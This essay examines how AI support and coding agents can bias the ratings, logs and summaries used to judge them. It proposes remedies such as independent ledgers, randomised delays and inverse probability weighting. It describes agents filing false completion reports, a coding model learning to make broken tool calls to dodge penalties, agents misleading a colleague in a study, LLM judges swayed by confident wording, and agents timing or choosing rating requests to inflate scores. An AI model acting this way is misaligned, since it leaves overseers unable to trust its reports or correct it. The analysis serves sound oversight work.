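# When an AI agent gathers the data used to evaluate it

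## How an agent comes to supply the evidence it is judged on

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by sending messages, running commands or issuing refunds. Businesses that deploy agents judge them by customer ratings, activity logs and written summaries, and the agent often helps produce all three. The business draws on this evidence when deciding whether to keep the agent and what to pay the vendor, and the developer draws on it when deciding how to train the next version.

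A hypothetical customer-support agent handles 10,000 refund conversations a month for an online shop. It chooses which customers see a rating request and when, and it writes the case notes. At the end of the month, it drafts the summary that the shop's head of support reads before deciding whether to renew the contract. This arrangement is close to what vendors sell. Intercom's support agent, Fin, decides when to ask for a customer-satisfaction (CSAT) rating, within settings that the business chooses, according to the technical documentation page *Submit a CSAT rating*. LiveChatAI's *CSAT Survey AI Action* describes a rating prompt that can appear automatically or on conditions that the AI triggers.

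The head of support is the overseer here. An overseer is the person, team, company or regulator that judges the agent and can correct, retrain or withdraw it. The evaluation channel is every step between the refund conversations and the overseer's judgement: asking, recording, filtering, summarising and reading.

An agent that works on this channel has a conflict of interest if its own standing depends on the result. The term comes from professional ethics, where it describes a person's position, not character. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, define it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action on a primary one. The University of New Mexico's Health Sciences Center adds that finding such a conflict does not imply that anyone acted unethically. For the support agent, the primary interest is an accurate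 account of how the refunds went, and the secondary one is a good score. Whether a model has interests in the full sense can stay open, because training can tie the agent's behaviour to the score either way. The vendor who collects a fee and a manager with a satisfaction target certainly have interests.

### Transcripts, logs and rewards

A language model produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 5512, $40", which ordinary software processes, returning a result or an error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's messages, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an AI travel agent may say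 in its last message that it has made a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

A log is a file or table to which a program adds an entry whenever something happens, and its value as evidence depends on which program writes it. The payment provider's ledger records each movement of money, and the support agent cannot alter it, so it is an independent record. The agent writes the case note "refund issued" itself, as part of its work report, which is its own account of what it did and achieved. The ledger entry and the case note may appear side by side on the overseer's screen and look equally official.

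Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements. Developers have usually paid annotators for these, often asking which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe a growing interest in also using ordinary users' ratings, the thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, because they cost the developer nothing and keep arriving. If the shop's ratings are used for training, they help the overseer evaluate this month's agent and also shape next month's.

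### Mapping the channel

An agent can distort the evidence at five steps between a customer's refund request and the sentence in the monthly summary that covers the conversation: asking (which customers get a rating request), timing (when they get it), recording (what goes into the notes and logs), filtering (which conversations and ratings are left out) and summarising (what the overseer reads). The same four questions apply to each step. For the filtering step, suppose the support agent tags every conversation when closing it, and the shop's statistics leave out those tagged "spam", "duplicate" or "abandoned".

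| Step | Who decides? | Who can edit? | Who gains from a good result? | What independent trace exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The agent picks the customers, within the shop's settings | The shop can change the settings, but cannot recover an answer nobody asked for | The manager with a satisfaction target; the vendor at renewal | The chat platform's list of all 10,000 conversations, rated or not |
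| Timing | The agent picks the moment | The shop, by fixing the moment in advance | The same manager and vendor | The platform's timestamps on messages and requests |
| Recording | The agent writes the case notes; the payment provider writes the ledger | The agent can revise its notes until the case closes, but has no access to the ledger | The vendor, if "resolved" triggers a fee | The ledger, and the customer's own messages |
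| Filtering | The agent, through its closing tags | The agent, and the analysts who write the query | Anyone whose target counts only the conversations that remain | Counts before and after the exclusions, if the platform keeps both |
| Summarising | The agent drafts | The agent, then the head of support | The vendor, since the summary informs renewal | The ratings and comments underneath, but nothing on what the agent considered and left out |

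The "who decides" column is the easiest to get wrong, because the people who choose the settings usually share the decision with the software that applies them. Fin lets a business send the survey when a customer replies with a positive message, when the customer stops replying after an answer, or in both cases. Someone at the business chooses the setting, and the software then judges whether each reply counts as positive. An overseer who writes only "the business decides" leaves out the software's part in the decision.

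Editing rights can be easy to miss because they are described in technical documentation. In the interface that Intercom describes, the business's own software shows the rating options and sends back the customer's choice. While an update window is open, a different rating sent later replaces the stored one, but the rating locks once it includes a written remark. This design sensibly allows for customers who change their minds, but it also means that the "who can edit" cell should list every program with the interface's access key, and someone should check whether the agent is one of them.

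According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its Fin agent resolves, including those where the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as resolved. If Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person, Intercom does not charge. It also reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer didn't answer. Even so, Intercom builds Fin, and its revenue depends partly on how readily Fin detects frustration.

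The steps to worry about in the table are those where the agent decides and the last column has little in it. In the shop, these are filtering and summarising. Recording is less of a concern, even though the agent writes the notes about itself, because the ledger records the fact that matters most. Filtering is easy to overlook because it can happen inside a single command. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The line it kept showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same line alongside warnings.

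### Side effects, trained habits and deliberate misreporting

If the map shows a bent channel, the repair depends on which of three causes bent it.

Most often, an agent probably comes to supply this evidence as an unintended side effect, which requires no motive on its part. Suppose that 7,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers end up satisfied, and that the rating request appears only after a friendly closing message. Such a message comes from 5,000 of the satisfied customers and 300 of the 3,000 dissatisfied ones, who are just being polite. One in five of those asked answers, all truthfully, so the shop collects 1,000 good ratings and 60 bad ones. *Fin AI Agent CSAT*, an older help page by Sher, gives the usual formula, positive ratings as a percentage of all ratings. By that formula the shop scores 94% when the true figure is 70%, because customers who never saw the request are not counted.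 A plain keyword match in place of the agent would produce the same score, so the shop has to change the rule for asking, and studying the model's goals or retraining it would be wasted effort.

Asking for a rating can also lower it. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (Bertram, Hollender and colleagues, 2025) describes standard practice at large software companies, where a request may pop up after five minutes of work or when the user finishes a task. It warns that users may give bad ratings because the interruption annoyed them. Anthropic calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected" and notes that it leans towards severe problems. If a shop compares ratings requested after a thank-you with complaints that customers volunteer, its two samples are skewed in opposite directions.

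A trained habit is different because the behaviour itself has changed in response to the score. The clearest account from a deployed product is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company behind Cursor, a coding tool. The company turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first the team discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, which is ordinary data cleaning. This meant that Composer could be penalised for failing a task only if its tool call was valid. Training lowers the probability of penalised behaviour, and because probabilities add up to one, unpenalised behaviour becomes more likely. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and the team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In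 a subtler case that followed, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question. The rate of editing fell until the team noticed the drop through monitoring.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the broken calls occurred. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and did it deliberately, but the mechanism works without any such insight, and their account doesn't establish which happened. The support agent's closing tags can create a similar problem. If the developer drops "abandoned" conversations from the training data, the agent isn't penalized for letting difficult customers give up. The same pressure can affect what the agent tells customers. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a booking agent trained on user ratings learned to report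 failed bookings as successful, since users could not see the failed tool call. Changing the rule for asking would not undo such a habit, so the developer has to change what earns reward and then retrain the agent.

The remaining cause, deliberate misreporting, is the hardest to establish. It would mean that the agent has information showing a statement is false and makes the statement anyway to influence someone's judgement. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) come close to observing this in *Trilemma*, using a simulated company workspace where personal agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employees refuse to work with a colleague after incidents of harassment, and another agent keeps pressing them for concrete reasons. Nobody tells them to lie, but of the 135 agents running open-weight models that pursued their employee's preference,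 107 gave reasons that their own information contradicted or presented a true but irrelevant consideration as the real reason.

Taraz and colleagues nonetheless decline to say that the agents intended to deceive. Their definition covers only behaviour, partly because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced its answer. That reasoning was also often muddled. An agent would acknowledge the evidence against its claim and then conclude that the claim was not really false. The agents had no way to be honest, keep the secret and get the employee's preferred task all at once. They were also protecting their users, with no rating of their own at stake. The experiment therefore shows that agents can mislead without instruction, but gives little idea of how often a support agent would do so to improve its score. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of false completion reports, sidesteps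 the question of intent and avoids the word "deception" as ambiguous. It compares two yes-or-no judgements: whether the final report presents the task as complete, and whether the record of execution supports that.

An overseer can first establish that there is a mismatch, then look for its cause. For example, a case note might say "refund issued" when the ledger shows no payment. If the payment tool timed out and the note template fills in that phrase by default, correcting the template should remove the mismatch. If the mismatch grows from one trained version to the next on the same test cases, the reward is the more likely cause. If it appears mainly when the agent has reason to think the overseer will rely on the note, and less when the ledger is in plain view, that would suggest deliberate misreporting, though a trained habit could produce the same pattern. In that last case, the safest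 response is to assume the misreporting is deliberate and move the record out of the agent's reach, since a new asking rule or a cleaner reward may not change the behaviour.

### Supplying the evidence and grading it

A natural response is to bring in an impartial judge. Zendesk, another seller of support agents, does something like this in the billing tiers it introduced in May 2026. If a customer sends no follow-up for 72 hours, a language model grades the text of the conversation on whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Only conversations that pass count as verified resolutions and draw on the client company's paid allowance. The grader is separate from the agent, but the agent still wrote half of the text being graded, which can include a confident statement that a refund is on its way even if no money has moved.

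Confident wording sways language models that judge whether an agent succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected runs of simulated customer-service tasks in which the database shows whether the agent succeeded. In one, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no such refund. Five language models, each tested under five different instructions, had to tell false claims of success from true ones. Advani scored each combination of model and instructions by the chance that it rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge also received the full specification of what the task required. The judges rated completion about 0.3 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for runs with phrases like "successfully processed",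 whether or not the agent had succeeded.

Most of those judges could see the tool calls and still went wrong, so part of the problem is grading, and a better grader might fix it. A grader would have more trouble correcting for how the data was selected. A careful reader given the shop's 1,060 ratings will correctly report that 94% are positive. But the file leaves out the other customers' opinions and doesn't show how many of those customers there are, so an outside firm reading the same file would lack the same information.

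Yang and colleagues similarly note that an agent's report is often the only account of its work that a developer reads before accepting it, and that an evaluator that credits stated success rewards the report instead of the work. They annotated 435 reports and found that over a third contained at least one claim that the records did not support.

A database field is still the agent's own report of its work if the agent fills it in. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks two database fields at the end, one showing whether the ticket is resolved and the other whether the refund has gone through. In the shop, the refund status would be better evidence because it comes from the payment system, while the agent may mark the ticket resolved itself. In one of the two benchmarks that Advani examined, agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a supervisor's database themselves, and often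 wrote "success" after failing.

A second party who can check the facts seems to help more than a second reader. In Advani's customer-service runs, false success made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service directly. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani says more such settings would be needed to show that this access caused the difference. Customers awaiting a refund can check their bank accounts, but the money may take days to arrive, and they have usually been asked for a rating by then.

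## Deciding when users are asked

When a refund conversation ends, the customer knows whether the agent was quick and polite, but usually not whether the money will arrive. A rating given then reflects both the service and the customer's expectation of being refunded, which comes largely from what the agent has just said.

To isolate the effect of timing, suppose the shop asks all 10,000 refund customers for a rating and all of them answer. At the end of the conversation, 9,000 are pleased because the agent has told them a refund is coming. But 2,000 of those refunds never arrive, so a week later only 7,000 customers are pleased. The same service scores 90% if the shop asks immediately and 70% if it asks after a week, even though customers answer honestly in both cases.

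The later score equals the earlier one, minus the customers who have since been disappointed, plus any whose opinion has improved. In the example, nobody's opinion improved, but a customer who resented a slow identity check might be happier once the money arrives. So early ratings can be too low as well as too high. They are likely to be too high when the agent makes promises the customer can't yet check.

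Immediate ratings can also rank agents wrongly. Suppose a second agent faces the same 2,000 failed payments but tells those customers that the payment system rejected the refund. If the news displeases all of them, this agent scores 70% both immediately and a week later. The first agent is 20 points ahead on immediate ratings, even though it delivered no more refunds and its customers lost a week in which they could have pursued the payment.

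### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem as two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including whether the payment has really gone through, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind. $EU(s, z)$ is the expected value, by the user's own preferences, of everything that happens afterwards. It depends on $z$ because people act on what they believe. In slightly simplified notation, the foresight value is

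$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the user's belief about the state of the world. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

where $P^W$ is the belief of a world model, a separate predictor of what happens next, and $z^W$ is the information that this predictor has. The formulas differ only in whose beliefs about $s$ they average over.

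In the refund example, a refund that arrives counts as +1 and a promised one that doesn't counts as −1. The 9,000 customers who trust the agent expect +1 each, so the foresight value is 1. An accurate predictor would estimate (7,000 − 2,000) / 9,000, or about 0.56, because 7,000 of the refunds arrive and 2,000 fail. The agent can raise the foresight value by sounding more certain, but that can't change the predictor's estimate if the predictor isn't given the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even for an inaccurate predictor, because its errors don't depend on what the agent told the user.

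They also prove that when an evaluator compares two agents after seeing only the first $N$ steps of what follows, the error is at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible values of a single step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. Each extra step therefore multiplies the maximum error by $\gamma$. This is a reason to wait before asking users, but a shop can't use it to work out how many days to wait. A customer who is owed a refund may know no more the day before it arrives than at the start.

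Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping chatbots. Each simulated customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, though some features were marked as unspecified. The customer had to ask about the features. The score, which the researchers called true utility, was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

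A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose which of two shops had given the better service. In the immediate-feedback condition, it chose based only on the conversation. In the hindsight condition, it first saw a simulated outcome, usually just whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The researchers then trained chatbots on these choices. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preference matched the human majority in all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people.

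Immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers liked but that served them badly. For Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71, meaning customers would have done better to leave. With simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large predictor with the chatbot's own smaller model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility was still 0.12.

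They then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, in ten scenarios with 20 people each. Half of each group used the model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used the model trained with simulated hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is based on this choice.

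| Training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

An overseer who saw only the first ratings would have judged the two models equal. Individual ratings varied by about one point around their averages, so with 100 people per model, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. After the outcome, the gap was more than one point, which chance would very rarely produce (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). For the model trained on immediate feedback, there was also no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well the purchase turned out.

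The models tested, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, are small and far weaker than the agents businesses deploy now, so the results provide little evidence about how readily a current model would learn to oversell. The measurement problem doesn't depend on the model's size, because it comes from what the customer knows when answering. Participants in the human study spent a median of about five minutes on it. They bought imaginary goods and learned the outcome moments after their first rating, so the study tested the effect of learning an outcome but not the effect of waiting a week for it.

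Hindsight only helps with what the customer finds out. In one case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said a $950 model was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and would never have learned about the cheaper one. Similarly, if a shop owes a customer a $60 refund but pays only $40, the customer will know after a week's delay that money arrived, but will still be pleased if they don't know the shop's rules.

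### Approval before and after people act

Evidence from a deployed assistant supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations in which users of Anthropic's model Claude had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to find conversations that put the user's own judgement at risk by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner word for word.

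Users approved of these conversations, where harm was still only a possibility, more often than of the average rated conversation, and did so for all three kinds of risk. Approval was well below average, and users often voiced regret, when the text contained signs that they had already acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs. In the wider set of Claude conversations that the researchers studied, some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then come back to write things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

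The one exception was that approval stayed above average when the conversation had apparently led users to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these users may not realise their beliefs are distorted. This resembles the dishwasher case, where a customer can correct an early rating only after discovering the problem.

These data were not collected to test timing. They compare different conversations, with no before-and-after ratings from the same person, and cover only people who chose to click. The classifier also used expressions of regret to help identify conversations in which users had acted, so the low approval in those conversations partly reflects how they were selected. The results fit the refund example, but a shop can't use them to estimate how far its score would fall if it waited to ask.

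### Why later review requests barely change ratings

Experiments that did randomise timing seem at first to contradict all this. *Wait Just a Minute* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on reminders to post a review. One randomly assigned 8,123 customers of a travel marketplace to receive a reminder or not, at intervals from one to 13 days after a tour or activity. The other involved 291,954 customers of an online fashion shop, with reminders from 16 hours to 14 days after the purchase experience.

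Timing affected how many people answered. In the fashion shop's earliest window, a reminder slightly lowered the share of customers who posted a review, from 7.78% to 7.31%. Two weeks later, the reminder raised it from 1.32% to 2.16%. The researchers think a quick reminder feels like pressure, while a late one prompts customers who meant to write a review but forgot.

Stone's press release about the same experiments, *Ask for Customer Reviews at the Right Time*, reports a negligible effect on ratings, sentiment and length, although late reminders made late reviews somewhat more specific. The results probably differ from the chatbot study's because these customers had already taken the tour or received the clothes before the reminder came, so they knew most of what they needed to know. Waiting another week gave them little new information, whereas a refund customer learns the most important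 fact during that week. A delay should matter most when the outcome becomes known during it, and much less when it falls entirely before or after that moment.

The timing of a request also affects who chooses to answer, and an average can hide the resulting change in the mix of answers. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) studied 189,842 bookings on a European travel site that randomly sent its first review request one, two, five or nine days after a trip. They counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the site's six-point scale as extreme. On the first day after travel, 55% of reviews were extreme among customers who had received the request, against 61% among those who hadn't yet. Their explanation is that people with middling experiences forget sooner about posting a review, and a request reminds some of them to do it.

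The day of the week makes a small difference too. Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, examined almost 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found that weekend ratings averaged 0.04 stars lower. They mostly attribute this to different people writing at weekends. They also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to be invited on a Wednesday or a Saturday. Neither found a statistically significant difference. In one, 661 people recruited online reviewed a restaurant, a hotel and a piece of software, and their ratings averaged 4.12 on the Wednesday and 4.07 on the Saturday (p = 0.33). In the other, a software review site emailed 12,500 users but got only 70 responses, which averaged 8.03 for the Wednesday email and 7.61 for the Saturday one on that site's longer scale (p = 0.41).

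Neither difference is statistically significant, and the experiments were much too small to establish that the day of asking changes ratings. The researchers estimated that the first would have needed at least 30,000 reviews and the second about 3,000 respondents. Bayerl and colleagues nonetheless advise businesses to send requests on weekdays, to avoid collecting negative reviews. That may be sensible marketing, but an overseer needs to see the negative reviews, and an agent that followed the same advice would raise its score without improving its service.

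If customers are asked for both a first impression and a later opinion, the first question may change the second answer, which makes it harder to measure the effect of waiting. Nordqvist (2026), in *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service*, reports on eight studies and eight supplemental replications by the consumer researchers Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien, with 16,311 participants. People repeatedly rated experiences such as games, food, songs and videos. Repeated rating made them notice change more, so their enjoyment fell faster when an experience was getting worse, and improvements stood out more when it was getting better. Annoyance at the questions didn't account for most of the results.

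These were short experiments on activities that people mostly do for pleasure, so the effect may not carry over to refunds. If it does, a customer who said "very satisfied" on Monday may react more strongly when the money is missing the following Monday. The shop would then overestimate how much opinion falls among customers it asks only once. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 in the chatbot study may also be overstated, because the same people gave both ratings within minutes. Answering twice doesn't explain the gap between the two chatbots after the outcome, since both groups did so.

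### A fixed delay or a moment the agent picks

All the delays so far followed a rule that someone set in advance. An agent that chooses when to ask creates a different problem, because it can respond to signs of the customer's mood. Fin's option to send the survey after a positive reply is a simple version of this, and a more capable agent could make subtler choices.

An agent could raise its score considerably by choosing when to ask for a rating. Suppose that at each of three points in a conversation there is a 60% chance that the customer is pleased, regardless of their mood at the other two. If the shop always asks at the second point, 60% of the ratings will be good. Now suppose the agent asks at the first point where the customer is pleased, or at the third if that hasn't happened by then. Only customers who are displeased at all three points will give a bad rating, and the chance of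 that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the score rises to 93.6%.

Real moods carry over from one message to the next, and an agent will misread some of them, so the actual gain would be smaller. But because the agent in this example asks every customer exactly once, a check on whether it skips unhappy customers would find nothing wrong. Only comparing the timestamps with the messages would show that requests tend to follow a thank-you. The agent may also be able to create the good moment, since it can naturally write "Your refund is on its way" just before asking for a rating.

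A fixed delay can produce a misleading score too, as the 90% shows. But the delay is the same for a grateful customer and an angry one, so the shop can measure the error and allow for it. If the agent picks the moment, the error changes whenever the agent gets better or worse at reading moods. A rise from one version to the next could then come from better service or better timing, and the shop couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

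Even if the request always goes out five minutes after a conversation closes, an agent that decides when to close the conversation still controls when the user is asked. The delay should start from an event whose timing the agent can't control, and a system outside the agent should send the request.

### Choosing a delay

When the shop should ask depends on what it wants to know. If it wants to know whether the agent explained the refund policy clearly, it should ask soon, while the customer remembers. If it wants to know whether the customer got what they came for, it has to wait until most customers can tell. The shop can use the payment provider's ledger to decide how many days to wait. If 95% of successful refunds arrive within six days, it might ask on the seventh.

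The delay should be counted from the customer's original refund request, because every customer has one. If it were counted from the day the ledger shows a payment, customers whose refunds never go through would never be asked. In the example, that would exclude exactly the 2,000 people whose disappointment accounts for the difference between 90% and 70%.

Asking later usually brings fewer answers. As a rough guide, if 10,000 refund customers responded at the fashion shop's rates with reminders, 7.31% would give 731 early answers and 2.16% would give 216 late ones. This may exaggerate the loss, because keen reviewers there could post without waiting for a reminder. Even with only 216 answers, the later score of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with about two points for the early score of 90% with 731 answers. For a shop that wants to know how refunds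 turned out, the later score is a much better estimate despite its wider margin, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't.

Marketers draw different advice from the same experiments. According to Stone, reminders backfire when they arrive before customers would, on average, have written a review anyway, and the wait should be longer for products that take longer to judge. This advice is meant to collect more and better reviews. An overseer can also match the wait to the product, but should give priority to the date when the outcome becomes clear, even if another date would bring in more answers.

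Waiting much longer than necessary may also distort ratings. Bayerl and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviews of more distant events tended to be more positive, and mention evidence that unpleasant memories fade faster than pleasant ones. Customers asked three months after a missing refund might therefore have forgotten how annoyed they were. A long wait also leaves more time for unrelated events, such as a second purchase, to influence the rating.

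The delay should apply only to the score. Customers need a way to report a missing refund on the day they notice it, and Nordqvist also distinguishes feedback that solves an immediate problem from a score for later analysis. He also suggests asking whether a question adds anything to the company's existing records. The company doesn't need a survey to learn that 2,000 payments failed, because the ledger can show that. Customers can better say whether they had to chase the money, or whether they spent it before it arrived because the agent had promised it.

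Participants in the chatbot study changed their ratings when they learned the outcome, so the shop could also include the outcome in the rating request. For example, it could tell the customer that it paid $40 on 3 May, or that its records show no payment, and then ask for a rating. This would help customers who haven't checked their accounts. The shop's own software should fill in the outcome from the ledger, because an agent that wrote the summary could again influence its own evaluation.

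### Randomising the delay

A shop that already asks for ratings as soon as the conversation ends can measure how much this timing affects its score. When a customer requests a refund, software outside the agent randomly assigns them to one of two equally likely groups. One group is asked for a rating as soon as the conversation ends, and the other is asked seven days after the refund request. Each customer gets only one rating request, the wording is the same for both groups, and the agent doesn't know which group a customer is in. The seven-day delay has the small advantage that a customer would usually be asked on the same day of the week in either group.

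With 5,000 customers in each group and one in five answering, the shop would have 1,000 ratings per group. In the running example, the scores would be about 90% and 70%, a 20-point difference with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. Assigning customers by lot makes the two groups alike before anyone answers. If many fewer people respond when asked after a week, some of the difference may come from who responded, so the shop should report each group's response rate next to its score.

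The ledger can then help explain the difference. Among the 2,000 customers whose promised refunds failed, everyone is pleased at first and nobody is pleased a week later. Among the other 8,000, the score is 87.5% at both times. A pattern like this would mean that early ratings are too high because customers don't yet know the outcome. If scores fell by the same amount among customers whose refunds had arrived, the shop would have to look for another cause, such as fading gratitude or a different mix of people answering.

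Testing several delays is more informative than testing two. Brandes and colleagues used four, and compared reviews posted the same number of days after travel from customers who had received a request and customers who hadn't yet. That let them separate the effect of the request from the effect of time passing. A shop could try no delay, three days, seven days and 14 days. If the scores were 90%, 83%, 70% and 70%, a week would be long enough, since customers learn nothing important after that. The shop should decide how it will choose the delay before it sees the results, because otherwise someone with a satisfaction target may find reasons to prefer three days.

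Detecting a small effect takes many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference when about 80% of customers are satisfied, the shop would need roughly 6,300 ratings in each group. If one in five customers answers, it would have to ask more than 60,000. A shop with 10,000 customers a month can readily detect a 20-point error but would need more than six months to detect a two-point one. The experiment with 70 responses shows the problem with running too small a test.

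The same method can measure the effect of letting an agent choose when to ask. In every conversation, the agent marks the point where it would ask. The software sends the request at that point for a random half of the customers and at a random point in the conversation for the rest. Both groups answer before they know the outcome, so the difference between their scores estimates how much the agent's choice adds to the scores.

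When the shop compares two versions of an agent, it should randomise the delay separately for each. The two chatbots in the human study had almost equal first ratings, but once people learned the outcome, one lost 1.09 points and the other gained 0.02. If a new version's score drops much further after a week than its predecessor's did, the new version is probably raising expectations that the service doesn't meet, even if its immediate ratings are higher.

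## Deciding which users are asked

The shop waits a week so that it learns what customers think once they know whether the money arrived. But waiting helps little if the agent picks which customers are asked. Selective solicitation means requesting feedback more often from people who are likely to be pleased, and it can raise a score a lot even when every answer is honest.

Suppose the shop sends its rating requests seven days after the refund request, when 7,000 of the 10,000 customers are satisfied and 3,000 are not. The agent chooses the recipients at the end of each conversation. The chance that a given conversation leads to a rating request is its invitation probability. If this is 80% for customers who turn out satisfied and 20% for those who turn out dissatisfied, the agent invites 5,600 of the first group and 600 of the second. A quarter of those invited in each group answer, giving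 1,400 good ratings and 150 bad ones, so the shop reports that 90.3% of customers are satisfied when the true figure is 70%.

An agent could come close to this without reading moods. In the running example, 2,000 of the dissatisfied customers sounded pleased when the conversation ended, but their promised refunds failed. If the payment system returned an error, the agent had better information than they did about how they would feel in a week.

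### The size of the bias

Write $Y$ for a customer's satisfaction (1 or 0) and $\pi$ for the invitation probability. A customer with a $\pi$ of 0.8 is four times as likely to appear among the invited as a customer with a $\pi$ of 0.2. The average among invited customers therefore weights each person by $\pi$, and with thousands of customers it comes very close to

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{invited}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi Y]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]}$$

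where the expectations are averages over all 10,000 customers. By the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}[\pi Y] = \mathbb{E}[\pi]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi, Y)$. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[\pi]$ gives

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{invited}} = \mathbb{E}[Y] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, Y)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]}$$

The first term is the true average and the second is the bias. In the example, the mean invitation probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The covariance is 0.56 − 0.62 × 0.7 = 0.126. Dividing this by the mean probability gives 0.126 / 0.62 = 0.203, which is the 20.3-point difference between 70% and 90.3%.

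The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so a shop with a million conversations would get the same wrong score of 90.3%, with a smaller margin of error. The number of invitations doesn't matter by itself either. If the agent invited 40% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones, the covariance and the mean would both halve, and the score wouldn't change. An agent that invites everyone with the same probability adds no bias, even if that probability is only 5%.

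Selection can also reverse a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose the next version serves customers worse, so that only 60% are satisfied, but is better at picking out the satisfied ones, inviting 90% of them and only 10% of dissatisfied customers. It invites 5,400 satisfied customers and 400 dissatisfied ones, so its reported score is 93.1%, almost three points higher than the previous version's, even though satisfaction has fallen by ten points.

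### Weighting the answers

If the shop knows the probability $\pi$ that each customer was invited, it can correct for the selection with inverse probability weighting, which counts each answer $1/\pi$ times. For example, a rating from a customer who had a one-in-five chance of an invitation counts five times.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Invited | 5,600 | 600 |
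| Answers | 1,400 | 150 |
| Weight per answer | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted answers | 1,750 | 750 |

The weighted score is 1,750 out of 2,500, or 70%.

The shop needs to know the probability of an invitation for each conversation, but it doesn't need to know in advance who is satisfied. Suppose the agent labels conversations "went well" or "went badly" and invites 80% of those that went well and 20% of those that went badly, but mislabels 1,000 satisfied customers and 1,000 dissatisfied ones. The unweighted score is then 80.6%, because the agent selects less accurately. Weighting each answer by the label its conversation received still gives 70%.

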